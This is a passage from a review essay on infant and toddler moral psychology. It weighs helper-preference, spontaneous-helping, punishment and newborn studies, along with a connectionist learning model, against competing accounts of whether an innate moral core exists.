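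The researchers think first impressions may count for more, since infants did slightly better when the inconsistent act came last, but they call the evidence tentative. They found no sign that infants give a bad act more weight than a good one, which fits badly with the negativity bias Hamlin proposed for three-month-olds. Earlier studies of babies up to twelve months also found no preference between inconsistent characters, although toddlers of fifteen to eighteen months did show one in one of those studies. In another study, even four-year-olds didn't distinguish inconsistent characters from consistent ones.

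Four kind acts should outweigh one unkind act for a baby who judges character, and also for a baby looking for allies, since friends sometimes take each other's things. Even a baby who only links each rabbit with good or bad events should prefer the mostly helpful one. The most likely explanation is that the preference is real in this show but fragile, and that infants lose track when a character changes how it behaves.

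### How the readings compare

| Result | Imitation | Relationship, with siding | Partner choice | Moral evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper preferred to a neutral block on the same path (6 and 10 months) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed helper preferred to failed hinderer (8 months) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberate helper and accidental harmer preferred (10 months) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
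| Taker preferred when it robs a hinderer (8 months) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmer preferred when its victim is unlike the infant (9 and 14 months) | No | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Helper of the needier character preferred (16 months) | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Helper expected to help only the same recipient (14 and 15 months) | – | Yes | No | – |
| Preference fades when a character is inconsistent (11 months) | No | No | No | No |

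*"Yes" means that the reading predicts the result, and a dash means that it makes no prediction.*

Imitation explains these results least well, although Spelke proposed it only for babies under ten months, and several of the results come from older ones. But even five-month-olds in the failed-attempts study had no preference between a character that tried to do what the puppet was doing and one that worked against it. If imitation explained their choices, they should have preferred the first.

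Relationships combined with siding explain the results in the table best. This doesn't prove that explanation correct, because one can usually suppose that the infant likes whichever recipient makes the prediction come out right. In the food experiment, though, the researchers decided in advance whom each infant would like, and the infants behaved as siding predicts. Moral evaluation and siding both explain nearly all the other results, and only the food experiment clearly distinguishes them.

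Hamlin and close collaborators ran most of these experiments, and no published replication is close to the size of ManyBabies 4, which tested only simple helping and hindering. With groups this small, an experiment would usually fail to detect a preference of 64 per cent. A run of successes therefore means either that these preferences are stronger than average or that some of the successes are due to chance.

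Combining the shelf show with the food test would be more informative than repeating either alone. Babies would first learn whether the tiger shares their taste in food or has the opposite taste, then see one dog knock over its shelf on purpose and another do so by accident. If babies are only taking sides, those who dislike the tiger should prefer the dog that harmed it on purpose. If they are judging intentions, they should still prefer the dog that harmed it by accident, even when they dislike the tiger.

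## Do infants and toddlers act from moral motives?

A baby who reaches for the helper may be judging its conduct or only siding with the climber, and gives up nothing by reaching. Helping someone takes more effort, and researchers can remove whatever a child might gain from it, such as a treat, to see whether the child still helps. Motives are therefore easier to test through what children do than through whom they like. But nearly all of this evidence comes from children of eighteen months or more, so researchers can infer little from it about what a six-month-old feels towards the climber.

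### Help that nobody asked for

In *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, Warneken and Tomasello (2006) staged ten small mishaps in front of 24 eighteen-month-old infants. In one, a man dropped a marker and strained to reach it. In another, he tried to put magazines into a cabinet but bumped into its closed doors. Each mishap had a matched control in which nothing had gone wrong, such as the man throwing the marker down on purpose or bumping the doors while putting the magazines on top of the cabinet.

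In six of the ten tasks, infants performed the helpful action reliably more often after a mishap than in the control, and 22 of the 24 infants helped at least once. In 84 per cent of cases they helped within ten seconds, before the man had looked at them or said anything. He never rewarded or praised them. Researchers have since seen toddlers help unprompted in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, though *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, a 2024 review, notes that the rates differ.

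The controls exclude a simple liking for picking things up or putting them back, since a child with that motive should also have fetched the marker that the man threw away. But the man in the control had no interest in the marker. As Paulus (2019) points out in *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?*, the infants may have been responding to his interest rather than his need.

Paulus separated the two by having a pair of adults want the same thing. For instance, both reached for a fallen drumstick, but one had several more beside her and the other had none. Children of three and a half favoured the adult who had none, but the 48 children of about nineteen months did not. Over six such tasks, the younger children helped the needy adult 30 times and the other adult 40 times, which is not a reliable difference. They helped neither adult on about three-quarters of the trials,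 so the set-up may have confused them.

If the result is right, toddlers like those who help the needy before they favour the needy themselves, since sixteen-month-olds preferred the helper on the steep hill in Woo's boulder animations. The result would also mean that early helping could come from a wish to join in with whatever an adult is doing.

### Why a reward can reduce helping

Children might help because they have learned that helping gets rewarded. Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, tested this with 36 German children. An adult at a desk kept dropping things and failing to reach them. Each time a child handed something back, the adult responded in one of three ways, depending on the child's group. The adult gave some children a cube that worked a jingling machine, praised others, and took the object from the rest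 without a word. Once a child had helped five times, the cubes and the praise stopped. The adult then dropped nine more objects, and the child had to leave a musical toy in the opposite corner to help.

| Adult's earlier response to help | Share of later trials on which children helped |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% |
| Praise | 81% |
| A cube for the jingling machine | 53% |

Each group had only twelve children, but those who had received cubes helped reliably less than those in either of the other groups. The children who had received nothing helped the most, though they should have been the first to give up if toddlers helped for rewards. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) had already found in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* that infants helped just as much without a reward as with one.

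Warneken and Tomasello explain the drop in helping after a reward by the overjustification effect, which psychologists demonstrated in a 1973 experiment on drawing. Children aged three to five who enjoyed drawing became less interested in it after they had drawn for a prize. The prize gives the child a new reason for the activity, which displaces the old one, so the child has less reason to continue when the prizes stop. This can only happen if the child already had a reason of its own. The drop is therefore evidence that the children had been helping for its own sake.

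A simpler explanation for the fall is that the children had come to expect a cube and may simply have been disappointed, which would not require any earlier motive. But this doesn't affect the 89 per cent figure, which is better evidence that toddlers don't need a reward.

The comparison with drawing also shows that the effect reveals little about morality. Children also enjoy drawing for its own sake, but it isn't a moral act. A toddler who enjoys handing back pens as a game would respond to cubes in the same way as one who cares about the adult.

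The 36 children were also the more willing helpers. Another 18 never reached the five acts of help because they would not leave their parent, never helped, or helped too rarely. Warneken and Tomasello acknowledge that rewards might encourage such children to help.

Rewards can make older children either less or more willing to share or help. Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016) found in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds* that three-year-olds who had received a reward for sharing equally were later less willing to share at a cost to themselves. But *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* describes an earlier experiment in which more four- and five-year-olds helped after an adult promised them a reward. These results are compatible, because promising a reward adds a reason to help, while ending one may remove a reason. Young children can therefore help with or without a reward.

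### Do toddlers want the credit?

Praise didn't make the toddlers help more, but they might still have hoped to impress someone. Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello (2012), in *Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped*, reasoned that a child who wants credit has to be the one who helps, while a child who cares about the person in need should be just as content if somebody else does. Behaviour can't show whether a child is content, so they measured the children's pupils, which widen with arousal when the light stays constant.

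Thirty-six two-year-olds each looked through a playhouse window at a screen. It showed a man drop the last can for his tower, or the crayon he was drawing with, and try to reach it without success. The researchers then measured the child's pupils during a neutral film of bubbles. Next, a parent carried the child into the playhouse, where the same man was reaching for the object in person. Twelve children were free to help, and ten of them did so both times. Parents held back the other 24. For half of these, a second adult picked up the object after a few seconds, and for the rest nobody did. The child then returned to the window, and the researchers measured the pupils again during the bubble film.

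When nobody had helped, the children's pupils were 11 per cent wider than before. When the child or the other adult had helped, they were 4 per cent wider. Children who wanted credit for helping should have stayed aroused when the other adult helped instead. Frustration at being held by a parent can't explain the difference, because parents also held the children who saw the other adult help. No group's pupils shrank on average, though, so the children who helped or saw help relaxed only in comparison with those who saw none.

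*Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016) reports a more direct test by Hepach's group, in which toddlers helped even when the person in need could not see them do it. Together, these results make it unlikely that two-year-olds help because they want credit.

These findings don't rule out that the children just wanted to see things finished. Hepach and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that toddlers are more likely to help people they feel sorry for. Their procedure also weakens this explanation. The man never completed the tower or the drawing, even after he had the object in his hand, so children who wanted to see something finished could only have been satisfied that he had stopped reaching. Hepach, Vaish and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need*, also found that children's arousal rose when one adult responded in the wrong way to another's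 need, but not in a nonsocial control.

Pletti, Scheel and Paulus (2017), in *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation*, object that pupils also widen with attention, surprise, mental effort and excitement. A child who wants to join in with the adult would be aroused while that is still possible and settle once it isn't. They point to an experiment in which twelve objects lay on the floor and the adult needed only six. Children with wider pupils picked something up faster but were no more likely to start with an object the adult needed, which looks more like eagerness to take part than concern.

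In another experiment, two- and three-year-olds believed they had spilled water on an adult's playground. Those who handed over a towel themselves calmed down more than those who saw someone else do it. A child concerned only for the adult's welfare should have calmed down in both cases. Hepach and colleagues call the remaining arousal guilt, and Pletti and colleagues count it as concern for oneself. But adults who have harmed someone also feel that they should put it right themselves, and most people regard that as a moral feeling. So the result is better evidence that the children weren't acting purely from kindness than that they lacked a moral motive.

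Toddlers also seem to enjoy giving. For *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves* (2026), Tan, Van de Vondervoort, Hamlin and colleagues filmed 134 toddlers in a game with crackers and a monkey puppet. Coders who saw only the children's faces rated their happiness from 1 to 7.

| What had just happened | Mean happiness |
|---|---|
| The child received eight treats | 4.3 |
| The child gave itself a treat, as asked | 4.2 |
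| The child watched the experimenter give the puppet a treat | 4.9 |
| The child gave the puppet the experimenter's treat | 5.2 |
| The child gave the puppet one of its own treats | 5.1 |

The researchers included the request to give oneself a treat because in earlier studies an adult had always told the children to give, and the children might simply have enjoyed doing as they were told. If so, the toddlers should have been as happy feeding themselves as feeding the puppet, but they were much less happy feeding themselves.

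But when the puppet got a treat, it pushed the treat through a hidden opening in its bowl and said "yum, yum, yum". Nothing like that happened when the child ate. The puppet's liveliness on a given occasion did not predict the child's happiness. Its performance could still explain much of the gap, because toddlers who only watched the puppet were nearly as happy as those who fed it. The children were no happier giving away their own treats than giving away the experimenter's, although two earlier studies of 20 children each had suggested they would be.

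### A stone for the aggressor

Eight-month-olds can't fetch things for people, so Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022), in *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, let them act by looking at a screen. When an infant looked at a shape for half a second, a stone fell and crushed the shape. After some practice, each infant had ten turns with two shapes that had eyes, watched a film in which one of these shapes repeatedly hit the other, and then had ten more turns. An infant who wanted to punish the aggressor should have looked at it more often after the film than before.

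The first 24 infants chose the aggressor more often after the film than before it, but the evidence was weak, so the team repeated the experiment with 24 more and found a clearer effect. Based on the estimate from the repeat, an infant who had looked at the two shapes equally often before the film would choose the aggressor about 70 per cent of the time afterwards. Three further groups of 24 saw altered versions.

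| Version | Bayes factor for a shift towards the aggressor |
|---|---|
| Stone crushes the shape the infant looks at | 1.7 |
| Exact repeat | 16.2 |
| Something lands gently on the shape instead | 0.19 |
| Stone hits the other shape half of the time | 0.17 |
| Film shows eyeless shapes that do not move by themselves | 0.40 |

*A factor above 1 favours a shift, and a factor below 1 favours no shift.*

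The gentle version matters most, because infants who found the aggressor interesting to look at, or wanted to keep an eye on it, should have looked at it there too. The version with the unreliable stone tests whether infants only expected something bad to happen to the aggressor. It is less decisive, because by then the infants had seen stones fall without any pattern and may have stopped expecting anything in particular.

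The shift in the main experiments was not reliably larger than the shift in the eyeless version, so infants may have been looking at whatever caused the collisions. Kanakogi and colleagues suggest that some infants still saw the eyeless shapes as moving on their own.

They also concede that they don't know whether the infants understood that they were punishing anyone. Infants might have thought that if one shape got squashed, the other should be too. *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds* defines third-party punishment as harming someone because they violated a social norm, and we can't tell from where infants look whether they had that reason. Kanakogi's earlier experiments showed that infants reach for victims, and an infant who sides with the victim or fears the attacker has a motive to see the attacker crushed without any idea that it broke a rule. The infants also gave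 up nothing by choosing, so the experiment doesn't test whether the motive would persist if punishing meant giving something up.

### A torn picture

A norm distinguishes a wrong act from one that merely upsets someone. Kassecker, Verschoor and Schmidt (2023), in *Human infants are aroused and concerned by moral transgressions*, looked for an early form of this distinction in 72 eighteen-month-olds. Every infant saw the same film of an actor tearing up a picture with one of two tools, but the instructions a woman had given the actor beforehand varied. She had told the actor to use that tool, to use the other one, or not to destroy the picture at all because it would make her sad. The tearing was therefore correct, a breach of an arbitrary rule, or a harm.

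The infants' pupils widened by an average of 0.16 millimetres after the harm, 0.04 after the broken rule and 0.07 when the actor had done as she said. Eight of the 24 infants who saw the harm showed signs of concern for the woman. None did after the broken rule, and one did when the actor had done as she said.

All the infants saw the same film, so a taste for certain sights or movements can't explain the result. Novelty is also a poor explanation, because the infants had evidently followed the instructions. Those who had heard the woman ask for the other tool looked towards it before the actor chose, yet their pupils widened no more than when the actor used the right one. Kassecker and colleagues argue that both violations were unexpected, so surprise should have widened pupils in both cases.

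The two actions were probably not equally unexpected, though. An actor who uses the wrong tool has done most of what the woman asked, while one who tears up a picture she wanted to keep has defied her completely. A better comparison would use an equally flagrant violation that upsets nobody.

Even if the harm itself moved the infants, they may have felt sorry for the woman without thinking that the actor ought to have stopped. Hume would see the beginnings of moral approval and disapproval in that sympathy, whereas Dahl and Killen's definition requires a judgment about what someone ought to do. Two-thirds of the infants showed no visible concern, and Kassecker and colleagues call for larger samples. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* offers some support from later ages. Three- and four-year-olds and adults also had wider pupils after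 moral violations than after conventional ones, although they looked equally long at both.

### Fun, friends and fair shares

Helping looks less impressive at home. In *Happily Unhelpful*, Hammond and Brownell (2018) asked 528 American parents of one- to four-year-olds why their children joined in with chores. The most common reason was praise, followed by fun and enjoying the parent's company. Caring about other people came fifth out of six. About three-quarters of the parents said the help was sometimes unhelpful. One fourteen-month-old, for example, liked to put rubbish in the bin and take it out again, and her parents suspected she had thrown away a favourite shoe.

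Laboratory tasks hide toddlers' playfulness. According to *Children's early helping in action*, a child who hands back a dropped object is almost certain to be useful, but a child who helps with the laundry may prefer to wad it into balls. Parents can only guess at motives, and a toddler who ruins the laundry may sincerely want to help. But most experiments on fetching can't distinguish playing from helping, because both lead to the same act.

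Wynn, Bloom and colleagues (2018), in *Not Noble Savages after all*, argue that early kindness is selective. In many experiments the adult first plays with the child, for example by rolling a ball back and forth. They report that when Barragan and Dweck replaced this game with a friendly greeting, children helped about half as much. They suspect that a complete stranger would get little or no help. The game might create a bond that the child feels it should honour, or it might only make the child less shy. If it only reduces shyness, the child was already concerned for the adult, so the drop alone doesn't show that toddlers care only about friends.

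Group membership also affects whom children prefer. Babies under one preferred a puppet that had chosen the same colour mittens as they had, and older children favour classmates who were randomly given the same colour T-shirt. In a study where infants chose between green beans and crackers, they preferred a puppet that harmed another puppet whose choice differed from theirs.

Young children look most selfish when deciding how to share. When they could choose either two items each or two for themselves and one for another child, most children under seven chose the second. Many even preferred one for themselves and none for the other child over two each. They gave up an item to have more than the other child, so their motive was rivalry rather than simple greed.

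Yet much younger children will sometimes accept a loss. Wynn and colleagues cite a study in which infants took a small offering from a nice character over a larger one from a mean character, and chose the mean character's only when the difference was extreme. Simple self-interest can't explain this, although a baby who liked or trusted the nice character would make the same choice. In *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, infants handed attractive food to an adult even when they had reason to want it themselves. A table blocked the adult's way, so the infants could have retreated to their parent and eaten the food.

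Infants can give something up for a person in front of them years before they will divide things evenly with a rival. Even when children do divide evenly, they can still favor themselves. When six- to eight-year-olds shared out four toys of different quality, they often took two each but kept the two best for themselves. To do this, they had to know the rule of equal division. No one has shown that a toddler who fetches a crayon for someone is aware of a rule like this.

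## Do the findings support an innate moral core?

The moral core that Hamlin proposed is a set of unlearned capacities for evaluating how agents treat each other. Children would acquire rules and principles later, so a toddler who knows no rule about sharing could still have this core. Saying that babies have such a core means claiming that these capacities appear early, are unlearned, and are moral. People on both sides of the debate sometimes treat evidence for or against one of these claims as if it settled another.

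A trait can be early, unlearned or moral without being all three. Adult teeth develop without learning but arrive late. Newborns recognise sounds they heard in the womb, which is an early but learned ability. They also look longer at a face than at a scrambled one, a preference that is early and quite possibly unlearned, but not moral. A preference for helpers at six months could likewise be early and learned, and even a preference present at birth might have nothing to do with right and wrong.

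### The argument from age

The fullest defence of an innate moral core is Woo, Tan and Hamlin's *Human Morality Is Based on an Early-Emerging Moral Core* (2022). They model it on the core knowledge systems that some psychologists credit infants with, which would be sketchy at first but would let a child learn quickly. They argue that infants are far less able than older children to absorb moral lessons or work out norms for themselves. Hamlin described infants' opportunity for moral learning as "limited at best" in *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers*. If infants nevertheless evaluate how others behave, the researchers reason, upbringing must be extending something already there.

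Woo and colleagues admit that very young children have little use for a moral sense as long as their carers have one. But human babies often depend on carers other than their parents, so they might benefit from being able to tell who is cooperative.

The best new evidence in their review rules out the explanation that infants like certain movements. In a 2014 experiment by Buon and colleagues, ten-month-olds watched one person comfort a human and kick a backpack, and another kick the human and comfort the backpack. The infants preferred to take toys from the person who had comforted the human. Both people had kicked and comforted, so the preference depended on who or what received each action. But the infants might have been avoiding someone who kicks people because that person is dangerous.

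*Moral Babies* (2025), a handbook chapter from Cambridge University Press, also argues for core moral responses. Its summary calls the evidence for budding moral distinctions in early infancy "highly compelling". But it leaves open whether the norms in these studies are moral or only social expectations, and how far very early learning shapes the infants' responses. Two of the three claims are therefore undecided, so the chapter's confidence can apply only to the first, that the capacity appears early.

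The evidence that a moral core appears early varies with the kind of behaviour. Infants seem to expect fair sharing, but Woo and colleagues found no sign that they expect others to help or to refrain from harm. Yet infants' preference for helpers seems to appear before their preference for fair distributors. Babies of three to six months have favoured helpers, but in one study ten-month-olds did not favour a fair distributor and sixteen-month-olds did. Woo and colleagues suggest that the core may treat fairness and helping differently. That is possible, but these responses would also appear at different ages if babies learned them one at a time.

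Woo and colleagues concede that six-month-olds could have learned about help from being helped or stopped themselves, and might extend their feelings about those experiences to a climber on a hill. They therefore regard younger babies as a better test, and call it less likely, "though not impossible", that experience alone explains the preferences of three-month-olds. They also say that the case for a moral core requires the results to be robust. They wrote this before ManyBabies 4 found no preference for helpers.

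### Five days old

*Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by Hamlin and three Italian colleagues on 90 healthy babies aged four to seven days. They tested the babies at a hospital in Catania during their first check-up. Each newborn sat on a parent's lap, 30 centimetres from a screen on which two short animations played side by side on a loop. There were two trials of up to a minute each, and the animations swapped sides between them. Someone who did not know which animation was on which side then timed the baby's looking from a video.

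In this version of the hill test, the characters were grey balls without faces. One ball started halfway up a slope, and twice moved up a little and slipped back. In the helping animation, a second ball came from below and pushed it to the top. In the hindering animation, the second ball came from above and pushed it to the bottom. A separate group saw a nonsocial control, in which the first ball stayed still until the second one pushed it.

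A simpler experiment used two animations without a hill. In one, two balls moved towards each other and ended up side by side. In the other, the second ball started towards the first, then stopped and backed away. Here too, a control group saw an inert ball in place of the first one.

| What the newborns saw | Looking at the helping or approach | Looking at the hindering or avoidance | Looked longer at the helping or approach |
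|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| The same, with an inert ball | 30.6 s | 30.8 s | 8 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| The same, with an inert ball | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering, repeated | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 of 18 |

If newborns had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about three times in a hundred. In the three social groups combined, 42 of 54 newborns looked longer at the helping or the approach. A split that uneven would occur by chance about once in twenty thousand experiments, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

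Geraci and colleagues preregistered the replication. They had planned to include the inert-ball control, but Geraci was moving to another university and would soon lose access to newborns, so the team ran the helping and hindering animations first and never ran the control. The replication confirms that newborns look longer at the helping animation. The evidence that they do so only when there is an agent to help still comes from the 18 newborns in the original control group.

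The team also showed the animations to students and asked them to write down what happened. More than 95 per cent of the descriptions of the social animations mentioned approaching, avoiding, helping or hindering, compared with about 10 per cent for the controls. Adults can evidently see helping in the movements of grey balls, but we can't infer from this whether newborns see it too.

### What did the newborns see?

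Poor eyesight is probably not the main difficulty for newborns. In UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts*, a news release from her university, Hamlin says newborns see fairly well up close and that movement attracts their attention. The balls were three centimetres wide, so at the viewing distance each covered nearly six degrees of the visual field, about eleven times the width of the full moon. Newborns can make out much finer detail. In *Premises of social cognition* (2020), newborns watched videos of a talking face that looked either straight at them or away. They later looked longer at that face than at a new one only if it had looked straight at them.

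A newborn who can see the balls may still not recognise help, which requires noticing that the first ball is trying to get up the slope. Many of Tan and Hamlin's five-month-olds never looked at the hilltop while the climber was struggling. Five-day-olds are unlikely to understand the climber's goal more easily, so something simpler probably holds their attention.

The looking times in the control group also suggest that simple features of the movement matter. These newborns had no reliable preference over the two trials, but in the first trial they looked reliably longer at the ball pushing the inert one down (22.8 seconds) than at the ball pushing it up (12.9 seconds). A preference for downward pushes can't explain why the other group preferred helping, because it would have worked against that preference. But it does account for part of the difference between the groups. The other group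 looked at helping for 15.5 seconds longer than at hindering, while the control group looked at the downward push for 5.9 seconds longer than at the upward one, so more than a quarter of the 21.4-second gap between the groups comes from the control.

In the original helping experiment, the preference also appeared only in the first trial (27.5 seconds of looking against 12.8). In the second, newborns looked about equally long at both animations. Geraci and colleagues had not expected this difference between trials, which did not appear in the repeat and may be due to chance.

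Replacing the climber with an inert ball removes its movement before the push as well as its agency. When the climber moves by itself, the helper's push continues its upward movement and the hinderer's push reverses it. A newborn that likes to see two things move the same way would therefore look longer at the helping. It would have no such reason to look longer when the ball is inert. Geraci and colleagues accept that the newborns may have been responding to this kind of alignment and not to anything moral.

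In the approach experiment, newborns looked at approach for 19.4 seconds longer than at avoidance, a gap at least as large as the one for helping, even though Geraci and colleagues describe both behaviors as clearly non-moral. A moral preference would explain only the experiments with the hill, while an attraction to figures that engage with each other would explain all of them. Geraci and colleagues also suggest that the visual system may pick out social interactions without much help from reasoning.

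The newborns were also choosing between events, whereas older babies in the hill test choose between characters. The balls were identical, so the experimenters could not have tested which one a newborn liked. Older infants look equally long after helping and after hindering, and Woo and colleagues take this as evidence that extra attention to helping doesn't cause the preference for helpers. This argument doesn't apply to newborns, because the only finding is that they pay more attention to helping. That shows they can tell helping from hindering and are more interested in helping, but not that they think well of helpers.

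The study is much stronger evidence that the response is unlearned. A foetus can learn sounds and tastes, but it can't watch anyone being helped up a hill. Geraci and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that babies of this age have experienced or seen help of this kind. Their argument about approach is less persuasive. They point out that people who approach a newborn may cuddle it, feed it or prick its heel, so the baby has no clear lesson to learn. But newborns get many more feeds than heel pricks, and they might learn in five days that it is good when something comes closer, though they would then have to apply this to two grey balls on a screen. Hamlin told UBC Psychology that the study makes it very unlikely that babies learn the preference entirely from experience, but added that it "doesn't settle that debate".

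### A network that learns without a moral core

Benton and Lapan (2021) argue that infants could learn to prefer helpers through association, the same way they learn about other things. To show that this is possible, they built a connectionist model, a network of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength.

A network of this kind receives an event as a pattern of activity across its input units. One pattern might stand for a character that moves in step with another. The activity passes along connections to the output units, where a second pattern stands for the network's prediction of what goes with that event. During learning, the prediction is compared with what actually happens, and a rule adjusts each connection slightly to reduce the error next time. After many examples, the network predicts that things will go together if they usually have in the past, and it can do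 this without being given a concept of good or bad.

Benton and Lapan suggest that babies learn in this way from a great deal of everyday experience. Babies could notice that agents who act concordantly, by matching or going along with another agent, are usually also the ones who interact. Benton and Lapan call this a second-order correlation, which here links how a character moves to something the baby may never have seen that character do. When the helper goes up the hill with the climber, the baby expects it to be capable of interaction. The baby expects less from the hinderer, which acts discordantly by going against the climber, and reaches for the helper.

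In five computer simulations, the model accounted for the pattern of results from the hill, ball and box shows. It also accounted for the experiments in which babies preferred a failed helper to a failed hinderer, and those in which they preferred a character that took a hinderer's ball. This is impressive because many psychologists read those last two results as signs that infants judge intentions or what others deserve.

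A simulation of this kind shows that a general learning mechanism could produce the results, but not that babies use it. Benton and Lapan also knew beforehand which results they wanted to reproduce. And a modeller has to decide how to describe each event to the network. If the description already marks an action as concordant, the network doesn't have to work that out, as a baby watching two puppets struggle with a lid would.

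Woo and colleagues object that concordant movement doesn't explain enough of the findings. An animal that shares out toys fairly isn't copying anyone, and neither is a cube that steps between an attacker and its victim. This is a good objection to concordance as the only explanation, but a weaker one to association, since a baby who can learn one regularity can learn others, such as which kinds of event tend to upset people.

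The newborn study is a bigger problem for the idea that babies learn the preference, because five days is little time to learn it. But it does not count against the idea that concordance attracts babies, because the newborns may have been responding to concordance. If so, each side is partly right, since babies are born with an attraction to figures that act together, but that attraction is not in itself a moral response.

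According to Surian and colleagues, an important issue between the two sides is domain specificity, or whether the mechanism works only on moral matters. They discuss the theory of a Universal Moral Grammar, which says that children are born with specialised tools for learning their culture's morality, much as some linguists think they are born with tools for learning a language. On that theory, a preference for helpers could be learned and still depend on something innate and moral. To rule this out, a study would have to show that babies learn about helping no more readily than about colours or shapes, not just that experience affects their preferences.

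### Knowing oneself from others

Ruffman and Kong (2026) argue in *A sociomoral quarrel* that the infant research does not clearly show a moral core, whether innate or early-developing. They review the main tasks, including those on helpers, fairness, aggression and hierarchies, and question whether the results replicate and whether the tasks require moral understanding.

Ruffman and Kong date the first moral insight to between 18 and 24 months. Around that age, children begin to recognise themselves and tell themselves apart from others. A child can then understand that another person has their own mind and may be sad when the child is not. Ruffman and Kong think children can feel empathy for others only from this point, and they expect moral development to take much longer.

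This date depends partly on what Ruffman and Kong count as moral. If morality starts with empathy, and empathy requires seeing the sadness as somebody else's, then no finding about a six-month-old's reaching could change the date. But their account also implies that each child should recognise itself before it shows concern for others. Researchers can check this by testing the same children over several months for both self-recognition, usually with a mirror, and helping.

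Some findings that Geraci and colleagues cite don't fit this timetable well. Newborns get more upset when they hear another newborn cry than when they hear a recording of their own cry, so they must somehow be able to tell the two apart. Babies as young as three months also show concern for others in distress, and that concern predicts how prosocial they are later. Neither finding shows that the baby knows whose distress it is, but the second suggests that later kindness grows from something present long before 18 months.

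Paulus found that children of about nineteen months do not yet favour the needier adult, which fits Ruffman and Kong's account better. The toddlers who preferred the helper on the steep hill were a little young for this account, but they only had to choose between helpers, not comfort anyone.

### Morality built in daily life

Dahl and Killen think the choice between innate and learned is a false one, because every change in development involves genes, cells, the brain and the surroundings. They hold that children *construct* morality through their dealings with other people. They point out that even young children have plenty of relevant experience, since they help and get help, and hurt others and get hurt. From these experiences children come to evaluate norms critically, including those of their parents, rather than absorbing whatever the adults around them do. As an example of how much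 children can change, Dahl and Srinivasan note that infants who hit, bite or kick their carers typically become children who condemn most violence.

*From action to ethics* defends a related view, the process-relational approach, according to which infants are not born with moral knowledge. It argues that those who claim genes write a "first draft" of the moral mind invoke biology without citing current work on how genes and brains develop.

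The complaint about the word "innate" is fair, but nativists can restate their claim without it. They can say that babies come to prefer helpers in any ordinary human surroundings, whether or not they have learned anything about helping. However, every surviving baby has been fed, picked up and comforted. If those experiences are enough to produce the preference, no study of ordinary babies can show whether it depends on them.

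Comparing babies with different lives could help answer this question. Zeng, Gill and Sommerville (2026), in *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, showed infants aged 12 to 24 months a scene with an aggressor, a victim and either a protector or a bystander. The infants then watched one of these characters share things out equally or unequally. The infants expected protectors and victims to share fairly but had no expectation about bystanders. They expected aggressors to be unfair in the first experiment, with 160 infants, but had no clear expectation about aggressors in the second, with 96.

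In an exploratory analysis, these inferences were related to how much social contact the infants had. Pereira (2026), describing the research for the University of Toronto, reports that infants who had daily contact with others both at daycare and with siblings were better at forming such judgements. This fits the view that babies build their understanding from everyday interaction, but it is also compatible with a moral core, which Woo and colleagues expect experience to expand. Families who use daycare also differ from others in many ways, so the link needs a study designed to test it.

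The result for victims is a reason not to overestimate what the infants understand, because being hit doesn't show that a character is fair. Infants who expect a victim to share equally may feel sorry for it and assume that a character they like will behave well in other ways.

Comparing cultures is another way to vary experience. Nichols (2026), in *Moral Learning*, notes that nearly every culture has moral prohibitions, but cultures disagree about whom they protect. The Mbuti, a people of the Congo, think it is wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to take from outsiders. Parts of Korea forbid marriage between first cousins, while Saudi Arabia permits it. Nichols argues that both the agreement and the disagreement leave an important role for learning. Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget*, treats culture as a third contributor to moral development, alongside nature and nurture.

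Moral differences among adults don't refute a moral core, because languages also differ and children may still have an inborn capacity for learning them. Infants' expectations are more informative, but the evidence on them is very thin. In the comparison of Swedish and Kenyan infants, only the Swedish ones looked longer at unequal sharing, but all were at least a year old, old enough to have learned how people around them share. The newborns in Catania were all White and had Italian parents, and nobody has tested babies of that age anywhere else with these animations.

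### What each account predicts

| Account | Distinctive prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral core | Newborns attend to whichever character serves another's goal, however it moves | Newborns prefer figures that move together, even when one is thwarting the other |
| Association | There is no preference at birth, and it grows as babies see more concordant action | Newborns prefer helping, as they appeared to in Catania |
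| Self and other | Each child recognises itself before it shows moral concern | A child who can't yet recognise itself responds to what another person needs |
| Everyday interaction | Babies who have taken part in more helping and conflict evaluate others differently | Babies with very different upbringings show the same preferences at the same age |

Researchers could separate the first two explanations with one animation, in which a ball tries to climb a slope but keeps sliding down. One character helps by pushing up against the ball to stop its slide, and another slides down in step beside it without helping. If newborns looked longer at the push, this would be the first evidence that they care about the ball's goal. If they looked longer at the two sliding together, the Catania result would probably reflect a preference for characters that move together.

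The associative explanation is harder to separate from the one based on everyday interaction, because experience is important in both. An associative learner could pick up the pattern by watching, whereas Dahl and Killen emphasize the child's own part in helping and quarrelling. Two babies who had seen the same amount of both but taken part to different degrees should develop alike if the associative explanation is right, and differently if Dahl and Killen are right.

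### Why six months is the wrong age to ask

Most of the debate has been about babies of around six months, but neither finding a preference for helpers at that age nor failing to find one can settle whether morality is innate. The moral core hypothesis predicts the preference, but so does Benton and Lapan's model, and so could a constructivist who thinks that six months of being fed and comforted is enough for babies to develop it. Finding the preference would therefore give no reason to choose between these accounts. The same holds at three months, though the learning accounts are somewhat harder to defend because babies have had less experience.

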